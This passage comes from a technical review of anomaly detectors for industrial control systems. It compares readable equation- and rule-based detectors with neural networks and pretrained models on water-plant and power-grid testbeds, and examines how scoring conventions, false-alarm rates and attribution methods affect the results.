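Between GeCo's equations and these networks are some older statistical methods, which are simple to describe but still hard to check against a plant.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a small number of weighted sums that capture most of the variation in the process values. The detector reduces each new state to those sums, rebuilds the process values from them and uses the difference as the residual. It works like an autoencoder restricted to linear relationships. Kravchik and Shabtai were surprised by how close its performance came to that of their neural networks, and suggested that many relationships in SWaT are linear. Their PCA model for single readings on BATADAL needed only 6 kilobytes. An engineer could print all its weights, but each sum mixes many process values, so no sum corresponds to a single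 tank or pump.

An isolation forest consists of many trees, each of which repeatedly cuts the data at a random value of a randomly chosen process variable. Unusual states end up alone after few cuts, so a short average path through the trees means a high anomaly score. A single cut, such as "LIT101 below 612", is easy to read, but the algorithm chose it at random, so it doesn't explain how the tank works.

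A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the windows of normal operation and raises an alarm for any window outside it. Inoue and colleagues' version tended to flag abrupt changes even when they were normal. It also worked well only when the researchers rescaled the test data using its own average and spread, which would not be available in advance to a detector running live.

### What nobody can read, and what the plant gets in return

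An LSTM with two layers of 64 units, the size Fung and colleagues use, has about 66,000 weights when it reads SWaT's 51 process values, while GeCo's model of the same plant has fewer than 250 coefficients. The LSTM is also harder to interpret because none of its weights corresponds to anything in the plant, whereas GeCo's inflow coefficient reflects the tank's floor area. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same log end with different weights. Kim and colleagues therefore train each network twice and keep the one with the lower error.

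Black-box detectors don't require anyone to build a process model or work through the plant's control logic, which Kim and colleagues describe as enormous. Inoue and colleagues note that the method uses only logs that plants ordinarily keep. A neural network can also learn non-linear relationships that nobody has written down, among any of the equipment in the log. In the first SWaT attack, which forced the valve MV101 open while the tank was full, Kravchik and Shabtai's network flagged the valve, the pump, the inflow and the level, although no one had specified how they were connected.

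Some of this benefit disappears in practice. Kim and colleagues first tried one network for the whole of SWaT, but it was inaccurate because the errors followed a different pattern in each stage. They switched to a separate network for each stage, which leaves out most of the relationships between stages. Their network for the first stage also never learned that P102 is the backup for P101, because P102 stayed off throughout the training data. GeCo has the same gap, but an engineer can find it by reading the equations, whereas in a network it may not show until something goes wrong with P102.

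A network can also get a low training error by repeating the latest reading, because most process values change little from one second to the next. Kravchik and Shabtai saw this when they modelled each process value separately, and their network was mainly good at detecting abrupt changes. Predicting further ahead detected more attacks but also caused more false alarms. Inoue and colleagues' two detectors both had trouble with gradual changes, which would be expected if the prediction follows a false reading as it drifts.

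### Pretrained time-series models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began testing models that need no training on the plant's data. Developers train such a model once, on a large collection of time series from many fields, and it can then forecast new series. This would remove steps 1 to 4 of the recipe, but it makes the shortcut worse.

Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, applied Google's TimesFM to SWaT. The model forecast each process value separately from its previous 100 readings, and they summed the errors. The sum jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. Once the 100-reading window lay entirely inside the anomaly, the model forecast the abnormal behaviour as accurately as it had forecast normal operation. They also fed TimesFM's internal representations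 to an isolation forest, which scored 0.48 out of 1, against 0.83 for PCA. PCA uses one fixed description of normal operation, so a long anomaly still looks abnormal. The study tested only one model on one plant, but the forecasting method failed even though Uray and colleagues chose its threshold to give the best result on the test data.

A second test supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) measured how often a window containing an attack got a higher anomaly score than a normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The pretrained model Chronos-2 managed about 27% on SWaT, so its forecasts were usually better during attacks than outside them. A plausible reason is that many SWaT attacks freeze a reading, and a flat line is easy to forecast. A larger model may not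 help, since larger versions of another pretrained model, MOMENT, did no better overall in a comparison of three sizes.

Better results exist, but on a different task. *ChronosAD* (Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier Chronos model only to turn readings into features, and trains a second network on those features. It scored highest on SWaT among the methods compared, but it learned from labelled anomalies and the others did not. Its score therefore gives little evidence about kinds of attack the plant has never recorded. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) addresses the harder task, with a model trained on synthetic data to detect anomalies rather than to forecast. On one measure, the model scored lower on SWaT than on the other four datasets with many variables.

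### Language models as detectors

Hermary and colleagues also fed sensor readings into four language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral, and passed the output to an isolation forest. The forest separated attacks from normal operation better with this output than with the raw readings. But the same models with random weights often did as well or better, so the improvement came mostly from the networks' structure rather than from training on text.

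A more direct approach is to have a language model judge the readings. Lenz, Raab and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tested this in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (April 2026). Their other detectors needed settings that only an expert could supply, such as the length of the plant's cycle, and they hoped a language model would need none. The model exceeded the capacity of a computing node with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory when they ran it on all of SWaT. The data format may be part of the reason, since a 100-second window of SWaT holds 5,100 numbers and a language model that reads them as text has to split most of them into several pieces.

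Lenz and colleagues then ran the detector on one stage of the plant at a time. Except on the fifth stage, where the readings vary little, it raised alarms almost constantly, so the attacks no longer stood out. The researchers also could not follow the reasoning behind an alarm, which made it hard to tell true alarms from false ones. These experiments were exploratory, and the paper describes them in only a few sentences. A bigger machine would solve the memory problem but wouldn't stop the constant alarms.

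Other researchers give the language model a narrower job:

- Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *IstGPT*, use it before detection starts, to draw the map of related sensors and actuators from plant documents, diagrams and data. A graph network then does the detecting.
- Kong and Youssef (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, have it classify network messages instead of process values, with a person reviewing its decisions.
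- *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) combines it with fixed checks and a running replica of the process. This detector caught all four of the SWaT attack scenarios in the test with few false alarms, but four is a small share of the 36 attacks in the dataset.
- *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) takes the decision away from the language model altogether. Invariants raise the alarm, and the model only interprets it afterwards.

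## Which kind catches more anomalies with fewer false alarms?

On recorded attacks against water plants, the best readable detectors have matched or beaten the neural networks tested alongside them, with fewer false alarms. On a simulated power grid, GeCo, the readable detector that did best on water, found twice as many attacks as a neural network but raised nine times as many false alarms. All of these results depend on how the researchers scored the detectors, and under some common scoring methods a detector that finds only one attack in ten scores well.

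### What the scores count

Researchers run a detector on a recording in which they have marked every attack, then compare the seconds it flags with the seconds they marked. Precision is the share of flagged seconds that lie inside an attack. Recall is the share of attack seconds that the detector flagged. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

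F1 runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 when given as a percentage, and is low whenever precision or recall is low. The version that counts every second equally is called point-by-point F1.

Suppose a four-day recording contains ten attacks, nine lasting ten minutes each and one lasting ten hours. A ten-hour attack is realistic, since *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-hour disruption among SWaT's attacks. The ten attacks last 41,400 seconds in total, and the long one accounts for 36,000 of them. Detector A flags every second of the long attack, Detector B flags every second of the nine short ones, and neither flags anything else.

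| | Attacks found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Detector B | 9 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Most plants would rather have B, but A has four times the score.

A second convention, "point adjustment", inflates scores much further by giving a detector credit for a whole attack if it flags a single second of it. Suppose a program randomly flags each second with a probability of one in a thousand. It is practically certain to flag some part of the ten-hour attack, and it has about a 45% chance of flagging each ten-minute attack. After the adjustment, its recall is about 0.93. Its 300 or so false flags are far fewer than the 38,000 credited seconds, so its precision is 0.99 and its F1 is about 0.96, compared with 0.002 without the adjustment.

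The effect on real detectors is smaller but still large. *SC-GAT*, a graph network that reads SWaT's network traffic together with its sensor data, scores 0.28 point by point and 0.92 after adjustment. Its abstract reports both scores, but many papers don't, and a reader who sees only a 0.92 can't tell whether it was adjusted.

Time-aware scores measure detection over stretches of time instead of single seconds. In the version used below, eTaF1, the credit for an alarm depends on how well it overlaps an attack, and one long attack does not dominate the score. PASAD, a statistical detector, measures how far recent readings have moved from the patterns in its training data. In tests by Wolsing and colleagues, it flagged 71.5% of SWaT's attack seconds but found only 44% of the attacks, and its time-aware recall was 4.9%.

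An operator cares most about the share of attacks found and the number of false alarms, where an unbroken run of flagged seconds counts as one alarm. These measures also have a loophole, because a detector whose alarm never switches off overlaps every attack and raises only one false alarm. Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025) close it in *Sherlock*, a set of simulated power-grid recordings, by counting an attack as found only if an alarm starts during it. They count an alarm that starts earlier as false and ignore alarms that start while the system is still recovering. They also recommend reporting the average delay before the first alarm and call point-based F1 generally unsuitable. Wolsing and colleagues instead treat an alarm as false only if it is at least 60 seconds away from an attack. The same detector output can therefore give different counts in different papers.

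Few papers let readers correct for this. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 609 papers proposing industrial intrusion detectors and found that they used 1.3 datasets on average. Wolsing and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that papers compare their detector with an average of 0.5 others.

### GeCo against five others

In their own, much broader comparison, Wolsing and colleagues ran GeCo and five published detectors on SWaT, WADI, HAI and BATADAL in one software framework. The five included the rule miner that yields thousands of invariants; Seq2SeqNN, the recurrent network by Kim and colleagues; and SIMPLE, which checks each process value against the range, changes and distribution seen in training. On SWaT, they also scored the 33 expert-written invariants.

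| Detector on SWaT | Point-by-point F1 | Time-aware F1 | Attacks found (of 36) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo (mined equations) | 86.2 | 70.2 | 31 (86.1%) | 4 |
| Mined invariants | 80.8 | 38.6 | 31 (86.1%) | 182 |
| 33 expert invariants | 79.0 | 41.6 | 19 (52.8%) | 3 |
| SIMPLE (learned limits) | 77.9 | 52.3 | 27 (75.0%) | 18 |
| Seq2SeqNN (neural network) | 17.5 | 44.9 | 27 (75.0%) | 36 |

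GeCo scores best on nearly every metric, but the ranking of the other methods depends on which one is used. The neural network does very poorly on point-by-point F1 because it flagged only about 11% of the attack seconds. But it detected eight more attacks than the expert rules did, and its time-aware F1 is slightly higher than theirs.

The mined invariants had the highest precision of any detector in the test, at 97.3%, but they also raised 182 false alarms. Precision stayed high because the false alarms were short and added few seconds of false detection. They would still have interrupted an operator about 45 times a day over the four days of attack recordings, compared with once a day for GeCo.

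GeCo raised about as many false alarms as the expert rules but found 12 more attacks, although Wolsing and colleagues describe the two as performing on par. The expert rules raised only three false alarms partly because the researchers had already discarded 16 published rules that raised too many. An engineer writing rules for a new plant would have to find out which ones to discard.

The readable detectors in the table find between 19 and 31 attacks and raise between 3 and 182 false alarms. The neural network falls inside both ranges, so readability alone does not explain the ranking. The readable detectors differ even more on the other datasets. Each cell below gives attacks found, then false alarms.

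| | WADI (14 attacks) | HAI (50 attacks) | BATADAL (14 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 11 found, 0 false | 45 found, 8 false | 14 found, 0 false |
| SIMPLE | 9 found, 8 false | 44 found, 4 false | 10 found, 4 false |
| Mined invariants | 6 found, 2 false | 25 found, 12 false | 14 found, 865 false |
| Seq2SeqNN | 9 found, 7 false | 13 found, 14 false | 2 found, 1 false |

The mined invariants found every attack on BATADAL, but they also raised 865 false alarms, so finding every attack is weak evidence that they detect anomalies well. On HAI, SIMPLE found one attack fewer than GeCo with half the false alarms, and its time-aware F1 was slightly higher (71.7 against 69.4). SIMPLE learns only a few limits per process value, yet it is competitive with every other method in these tables.

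GeCo's weakness is its recall on WADI. It found 11 of 14 attacks but flagged only 32.1% of attack seconds, against 43.6% for SIMPLE, and its point-by-point F1 was slightly lower (47.7 against 49.8). Missing part of an attack matters less if the first alarm is enough to send someone to look, but an alarm that clears during an attack may lead an operator to think the problem is over.

### How far to trust the comparison

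GeCo's developers also ran the test. They chose its alarm threshold and cap separately for each dataset, which a plant without recorded attacks could not do in the same way. When they varied these settings, performance on BATADAL stayed close to its best over a wide range, while HAI needed a higher threshold than the other datasets. They also ran GeCo with default settings on simulated attacks against the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. After training on five and a half hours of data, it detected all five attacks immediately and raised no false alarms in a test of under seven hours. This is good evidence that GeCo works beyond water systems, though five attacks are very few.

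The detectors compared with GeCo may also have scored lower than they should have. Wolsing and colleagues used reimplementations and printed the original results beside their own where these existed. The original paper on mined invariants reported finding every attack on WADI, but the rerun found 42.9%. On SWaT, the original figure was 91.7%, higher than GeCo's. Seq2SeqNN originally found 80.6% of SWaT's attacks with 20 false alarms, and the rerun found 75.0% with 36. We can't tell from these numbers whether the reruns performed worse than they should have or the original scores were too high.

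A bigger limitation is that the only neural network in the comparison dates from 2019. Later work suggests that neural networks can do better than this one did. Nijsse and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder, without tuning it, for a study of plants that share one detector but not their data. Scored on individual readings five seconds apart, without point adjustment, it reached an F1 of 0.77 on SWaT, close to the expert invariants' 0.79 and far above Seq2SeqNN's 0.175. On the other datasets it fell well behind GeCo, scoring 0.26 against 0.48 on WADI and 0.47 against 0.82 on BATADAL.

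The same autoencoder's score also depended heavily on data preparation. Its first F1 on SWaT was 0.27. The plant's chemical analysers had drifted by up to 18 times their normal spread between the clean recording and the attack recording, probably because reagents ran down and probes fouled, and the network flagged the drift as an anomaly. A scaling fault lowered the score further by dividing the values of six constant actuators by almost zero. Removing the analysers and fixing the scaling raised F1 to about 0.76.

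So a network can gain almost fifty points without any change to its design. But it then no longer receives the analysers' readings, and one of SWaT's attacks falsifies such a sensor. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) proposes controlled comparisons to separate three causes of failure that most published scores mix: a model of normal operation that no longer fits the plant (as in this case), attacks that leave too little trace, and badly chosen thresholds.

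Other recent results are harder to place:

- Pinto et al. (2026) report that a neural network combining several kinds of plant data found 24 of 26 "relevant" SWaT attacks. As a share, 92% beats GeCo, but the network had ten fewer attacks to find. Their other figure, an AUC of 0.87, means that a randomly chosen attack moment outscores a randomly chosen normal one 87% of the time. AUC is independent of the alarm threshold, so it gives no count of false alarms.
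- *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to extract invariants and statistical tests to check them. These rules found 29 of SWaT's 36 attacks and 13 of 15 on WADI. The reported F1 scores, 89.25 and 92.86, are not comparable with GeCo's, because the recall in them is the share of attacks found. Worked backwards, they imply a precision of about 100%.
- Zhou and colleagues found that the logic they had recovered from PLC recordings outscored seven neural detectors on SWaT, including the autoencoder-based USAD and DAGMM. They too were scoring their own method, and against networks that were already several years old.

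These studies split the data differently, drop different sensors and count attacks differently, so their figures don't show whether a strong network from 2026 would beat GeCo. Even so, they make it unsafe to conclude from Seq2SeqNN's results that neural networks are poor detectors.

All of them also have a problem with their test data. SUTD, the Singapore university that runs the SWaT testbed, lists recordings up to March 2026 in its *Summary of available datasets*. Nijsse and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still used the December 2015 recording, as most comparisons do. Anyone who designs a detector today can look up every attack in that recording beforehand. This can favour either kind of detector, since an engineer may choose rules with the known attacks in mind and a programmer may keep adjusting a network until its score rises.

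### Thirteen attacks or thirty-one?

Wolsing and colleagues report that mined invariants detected 31 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Geumhwan Cho (2026), cited by Nijsse and colleagues, audited the whole SWaT attack record and found that mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16. By that count, invariants would miss more than half of the attacks on the plant where researchers have studied them most.

Nijsse and colleagues give two reasons. Some attacks hit parts of the plant without the meters a rule would need, and others change the process no more than normal noise does. Their own audit shows the first effect. They mined only two types of rules, one linking a pump or valve to the flow it should produce and the other linking a tank's level to the flows in and out. Five such rules exposed 12 of 35 attacks (one fewer because they merge adjoining attacks), and nine rules exposed 20. The larger set produced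 a few more violations in clean data, but never in more than 0.51% of the readings in any of the ten stretches they checked.

A rule miner can catch more attacks by producing more rules. The one in Wolsing and colleagues' test produces thousands, but some of its 31 detections may be luck. Attacks fill about 12% of the SWaT test recording, leaving roughly 84 hours of normal operation, so its 182 false alarms average one every 28 minutes. If they occurred at random, a fifteen-minute attack would have about a 40% chance of coinciding with at least one. The true figure is probably lower because false alarms usually come in clusters. Wolsing and colleagues also suspect luck when rival detectors caught attacks that GeCo missed. On WADI's first attack, for instance, the mined invariants and the neural network both raised alarms only at the end, while the plant was settling down again.

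The audits also use different criteria for counting an attack as detected. Wolsing and colleagues require only one brief alarm during the attack. Nijsse and colleagues require more than 1% of the attack's readings to break a rule, which means at least six minutes of readings for the ten-hour attack.

Some attacks have no effect that a detector could find. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a live hacking event on SWaT, where invariants written from the plant's design immediately caught 10 of 18 attacks. Six of the other eight had not disturbed the process by the time observation ended, so they violated no invariant. The invariants also did not cover the water's chemical properties or the backwash stage.

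A neural network trained on the same process values would have missed the six harmless attacks too, though it might have done better on the water chemistry. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* that the same sensor behaviour can be normal with one setting of the pumps and valves and abnormal with another, and that many networks have no explicit way to represent this. These networks can still learn it because their inputs include the pump and valve settings, but training doesn't force them to. An attacker who knows the plant and the detector well enough can evade either kind.

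Gaps in rules can at least be repaired. Zhu, Ding and colleagues, in *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems*, add time-dependent conditions to mined rules and report a substantial rise in recall. The figure of 13 to 16 is therefore best read as a result for particular rule sets on a particular plant, though it does suggest that a handful of mined rules may not cover everything.

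### A power grid is harder

The Sherlock test applied the same detectors to a different kind of process. Wagner and colleagues simulated a medium-voltage grid with 12 distribution substations and the communication network that controls it. The simulation ran demand and generation at 14 times normal speed, so the 12 hours of training data and 12 hours of test data each cover about a week. The attacks included commands that opened circuit breakers and blacked out a substation, and a slow upward drift in a reported voltage. In the subtlest attack, the intruder reduced a generator's output while sending the control centre false readings that continued the earlier trend.

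On the full data, PASAD and the mined invariants produced one continuous alarm for most of the test, and the other three detectors did only moderately well. Ordinary operation caused this, because when the grid operator switches off a line for maintenance, power takes other routes and the currents elsewhere settle at values that may never have occurred in training.

Wagner and colleagues then removed the measurements that had changed substantially between training and testing, and got these results. (The dataset's description lists 17 attacks, but the results count 18.)

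| Detector on the small grid | Attacks found (of 18) | False alarms | False alarms caused by routine events | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 16 | 33 | 33 | 81 s |
| GeCo | 15 | 94 | 30 | 76 s |
| Seq2SeqNN | 7 | 10 | 0 | 150 s |
| Mined invariants | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| PASAD | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |

Wagner and colleagues point out that no plant could use this filter, because any measurement in a real grid may eventually change in the same way. The numbers are an estimate of how a detector might perform if it were also given the maintenance schedule.

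GeCo did not repeat its record on the water plants. It went from 4 false alarms in four days to 94 in 12 hours, and routine events explain only 30 of them. The result is more credible because Wagner and Wolsing both helped build GeCo. Of the detectors that worked at all, the neural network raised the fewest false alarms, but it missed 11 attacks and took twice as long to detect the others. SIMPLE looks best here. All its false alarms came from switching and maintenance, so an operator with the schedule could dismiss them.

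This test used the smallest of Sherlock's three grids, and the researchers published no detector scores for the two larger ones. Some detectors had difficulty training even on the smallest.

### How many false alarms can a control room absorb?

A detector that checks once a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy seconds raises about 86 false alarms a day. Under ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing process alarms, about 150 alarms a day are likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about 300 are the most that one can manage. These figures cover every alarm in the plant, so this detector alone would use more than half of the acceptable load. At the same error rate, six separate networks, one for each stage of SWaT, would together raise about 520 false alarms a day.

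These figures overstate the operator's load in one respect, because errors tend to come in runs. A noisy reading that crosses a threshold usually stays across it for several seconds, so 86 flagged seconds might reach the operator as ten alarms. This is why it helps so much to wait for an error to persist, or to accumulate it as GeCo does.

On SWaT, GeCo and the expert rules raised about one false alarm a day or fewer, SIMPLE between four and five, the neural network nine and the mined invariants about 45. These rates seem manageable, but SWaT has only 51 process values. If false alarms grew in proportion, a plant with a thousand would get about 20 a day from GeCo and about 900 from the mined invariants. On Sherlock, GeCo's 94 false alarms amount to 188 a day at the speed of the recording, which is over the acceptable load, or 13 a day if spread across the simulated week.

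Testbed scores can also overstate a detector's precision in a real plant, where attacks are much rarer. On a recording like SWaT's, where attacks fill 12% of the time, a detector that flags 80% of attack seconds and 0.1% of normal ones has a precision of 99%. In a plant that suffers one hour of attack a year, the same detector with the same settings has a precision of about 8%, because there are many more normal seconds that can trigger false alarms. A published precision therefore applies to a plant only if the plant is under attack for the same share of the time as the testbed was. In a plant attacked once a year, even one false alarm a day adds up to 365 for each real attack.

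Equipment faults improve these odds, because pumps clog and sensors stick far more often than intruders break in, and an alarm that leads a technician to a failing pump is useful. The size of the improvement is unknown for the detectors compared here, because the SWaT, WADI, HAI and BATADAL recordings label only attacks. In the tables, an alarm triggered by a real but unlabelled fault counts as false.

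## Can operators tell what an alarm means?

When an alarm goes off, an operator needs to know where the trouble is, what the reading should have been, whether the problem is real and what to check first. A detector made of short equations includes most of this information in the alarm. A neural network gives only a score, so other software has to trace the score to a part of the plant. That software often picks the wrong part, although it has improved since 2024.

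### What comes with a violated equation

Wolsing and colleagues trace one SWaT attack from alarm to cause. The attacker fixed DPIT301, a pressure meter in the third stage, at a value above 40. GeCo's equations for DPIT301 and for LIT401, the level in the next tank, both failed, which narrowed the search to a small part of the plant. Plotting the measured pressure against the predicted pressure then showed that the reading was well above what the rest of the plant implied. The predictions were also much noisier than before or after the attack. An engineer would start with the meter, and wouldn't need to know any machine learning to do so.

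On average over four datasets, GeCo's failed equations were half a step from the point of attack on a graph that links each process value to the others in its equation. The average leaves out process values with no links, such as the reserve pump P102, so it slightly overstates how closely GeCo locates attacks.

When a hand-written invariant fails, operators can see what to check. If the rule "MV101 open ⇒ FIT101 above 0.1" is violated, either the valve is reported open but isn't, the flow meter is faulty, or no water is arriving, and a technician can check each possibility. The violation alone doesn't show whether the alarm is real, but an operator who knows that someone is servicing the meter can dismiss it at once.

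### How attribution methods work

The simplest way to locate an anomaly with a neural network is to rank the process values by prediction error. Attribution methods try to trace the error back to the inputs that produced it.

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a payout among players who contributed jointly. Here the players are the network's inputs and the payout is its output. For a set of inputs $S$, let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in $S$ keep their real values and the software replaces all the others with typical ones. With $n$ inputs in the full set $N$, the share of input $j$ is

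$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average change in the score when input $j$ is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a detector reads only a tank's level and inflow. Its score is 0.12 with both real readings, 0.06 with the real level and a typical inflow, 0.04 with the real inflow and a typical level, and 0.02 with typical values for both. The real level raises the score by 0.04 if it is added first and by 0.08 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.06. The inflow's share is 0.04. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.12.

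A window of 50 readings of each of SWaT's 51 process values has 2,550 inputs. That is far too many to try every combination, so the SHAP software samples some and estimates each input's share of the prediction. SHAP also explains one output at a time, but a detector predicts all the process values. Fung and colleagues, like earlier researchers, therefore applied SHAP to the value with the largest prediction error. If that value is only a symptom of the anomaly, SHAP explains the wrong prediction.

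A saliency map uses the network's gradients instead, meaning the rate at which the total error $E$ would change if an input changed slightly. Each input's score is its value times its gradient:

$$s_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}$$

If the scaled level is 0.9 and the error rises by 0.2 per unit of level, the level scores 0.18. This is quick to compute, but because the score multiplies the input by the gradient, a closed valve recorded as zero scores zero however steep the gradient. Integrated gradients, a refinement, avoids this by measuring each input's distance from a baseline state. Someone then has to choose the baseline, and a plant that fills, drains and idles has no single normal state. Gradient methods also need a detector that has gradients, so the Bristol researchers in the Communications of the ACM report couldn't use integrated gradients on one of their two detectors.

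The operator gets a list of process values with scores. The list can also show the network's prediction as the expected reading, but it does not explain why the network predicted that value.

### How often the list starts in the right place

Fung and colleagues ran the broadest test of these methods. They built five detectors: three neural networks (a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM), the statistical detector PASAD, and AR, a linear model that predicts each process value from its own last ten readings. They adapted eight attribution methods: SHAP, saliency maps, three refinements of saliency maps, a method that replaces one process value and records the change in error, and LIME and LEMNA, which vary the input and fit a simple model to the results.

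The test data came from 47 attacks on SWaT and WADI, which altered 67 process values in total, and from 89 anomalies that the researchers created in the Tennessee Eastman chemical simulator. The researchers knew which sensor or actuator was the source of each of the 156 alterations.

The first test was an artificial task in which one changed input was the only source of error. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best. With the convolutional network on SWaT, SHAP and saliency maps ranked the changed input between second and third on average, while ranking inputs by error put it around sixteenth.

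On the attacks and simulated anomalies the advantage disappeared. This table shows the results of ranking by error at the moment each detector raised its alarm:

| Detector | Altered value first on the list | Altered value in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |
| GRU | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% |
| AR | 8% | 35% |

Kravchik and Shabtai had earlier located eight attacks this way, but they had checked only ten of SWaT's attacks. A technician who went to the first item on the convolutional network's list would go to the wrong place about six times in ten. PASAD and AR probably did worse because they model each process value separately and so can't connect a disturbance in one part of the plant with its effects elsewhere.

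The attribution methods did even worse at that moment. For the convolutional network, ranking by error placed the altered value 19% of the way down the list on average, compared with 22% for SHAP, 25% for LEMNA and 26% for saliency maps.

### Why timing and valves defeat the methods

Alarms are hard to interpret mainly because they seldom come at a good moment for working out the cause. If the alarm comes within a few seconds, the 50-reading window still contains mostly normal data. If it comes minutes later, pumps and valves across the plant have reacted and their readings look abnormal too. The alarm for the attack on the water-quality sensor AIT504 came late.

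The best time is 50 to 99 seconds after the attack starts, when the window contains the attack but few of its consequences. Only 31 of the 302 detections by the three neural networks fell in that range, while 146 came earlier and 125 later.

Fung and colleagues then recomputed the lists with a window that began exactly when the attack did. The table shows the average position of the altered value for the convolutional network, where 0 is the top and 0.5 is what a random order would give.

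| Method | Window at the alarm | Window starting with the attack | Same window, for attacks the network missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

LEMNA became the best method for all three networks, and it worked even on attacks that had raised no alarm. But control room operators don't know when an attack started, so these gains apply mainly to later investigations, when an engineer can move the window back and forth over stored data.

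The methods are also worse at identifying altered pumps and valves that are either on or off. With a well-timed window, LEMNA ranked altered sensors at 0.085 for the convolutional network and continuously adjustable actuators at 0.034, but on/off actuators at 0.291 (lower is better). SHAP had the same weakness. Fung and colleagues think the likely cause is that the methods treat a valve's state as a number that could take any value. This is a serious gap for a waterworks, where forcing a valve open or a pump off is an obvious way to do damage.

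An intruder can also deliberately make the list less accurate. In the simulated chemical plant, the convolutional network took about 1,230 seconds to detect a reading that climbed slowly to its false value, compared with 200 for a sudden change to the same value. LEMNA's average position went from 0.117 for the sudden change to 0.551 for the slow one, slightly worse than a random order. This comparison covers only five sensors, but the effect appeared with all three networks. Altering several process values at once also made most methods less accurate.

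### Combining methods, and what has changed since

Ranking by error works better for sensors and the attribution methods work better for adjustable actuators, so Fung and colleagues combined them. They added the scores from the error, the saliency map and LEMNA, giving the last two more weight when the process value is an actuator. The combination beat each method alone and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. For the LSTM on SWaT, ranking by error left the altered value off a ten-item list in roughly 40% of cases, compared with roughly 20% for the combination.

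Seven people who work with industrial control systems rated how useful lists of an alarm's possible causes would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A ten-item list averaged 1.57 if it missed the actual cause 40% of the time, 2.86 if it missed 20%, and 4.29 if it missed 5%. Showing every process value, which can't miss the cause, averaged only 2.43. One participant supervised operators, but most of the others worked in security or engineering, and all seven were rating a hypothetical display.

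Later researchers have mostly worked on how these methods replace values. To test FIT101, SHAP replaces its reading with a typical one, which can produce a plant state with a shut valve and water flowing through it. The network was not trained on such states, so its output for them means little. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, instead search the normal recording for windows that match the present one in every other process value, and take replacement values only from those windows. They report that this found the true source more often on SWaT with several detectors. It should help least with late alarms, because a badly upset plant may have no close match in the normal data.

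*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) uses a model of which process values affect which others. The model ranked the true source first in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for integrated gradients. However, one of the paper's examples may be wrong. It describes SWaT's Attack 1 as a manipulation of the level sensor LIT101 and credits the model with identifying LIT101. In the SWaT attack log that Woo and colleagues use, the first attack forces the valve MV101 open, which makes the level rise. Unless the paper numbers the attacks differently, the model identified a symptom rather than the source. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) also uses the dependencies between process values, and applies them to a SWaT tank overflow that began with a compromised level sensor.

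### Six engineers and one tank

Wolsing and colleagues interviewed six engineers for about 35 minutes each to test whether people could use GeCo's alarms. The researchers explained the SWaT tank, demonstrated GeCo on one attack, then presented three other attacks and one false alarm in random order. Each engineer had to explain what had happened and how they would respond.

Only one of the 18 answers about real attacks was wrong. For every attack, the engineers proposed sensible checks, such as measuring the true water level or switching a pump to see whether the level changed. Several said they could narrow the search because the alarm was tied to a specific process value. Three asked whether they could try GeCo in their own plants.

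Three of the six recognised the false alarm. Two more said they couldn't find an attack, which is close to the right answer, and the paper doesn't report the sixth's answer. This result matters more than the 17 correct answers, because a real plant sees far more false alarms than attacks. One of the engineers who found no attack argued that someone who runs the plant would know whether the behaviour was expected. That is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because its participants were new to the tank.

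The study was small, with six engineers answering three times each. If the 18 answers were independent, they would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%, but answers from the same engineer aren't independent. The researchers recruited people from their own professional and personal networks, and chose the tank because it is quick to understand. The six worked in areas such as testbed engineering, security consulting and software development, and none was listed as a control-room operator. None of them saw the same attacks with a neural network's alarm or a plain chart of the readings. The study therefore shows that engineers can read GeCo's alarms for a simple tank, but not how much GeCo helped them.

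### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

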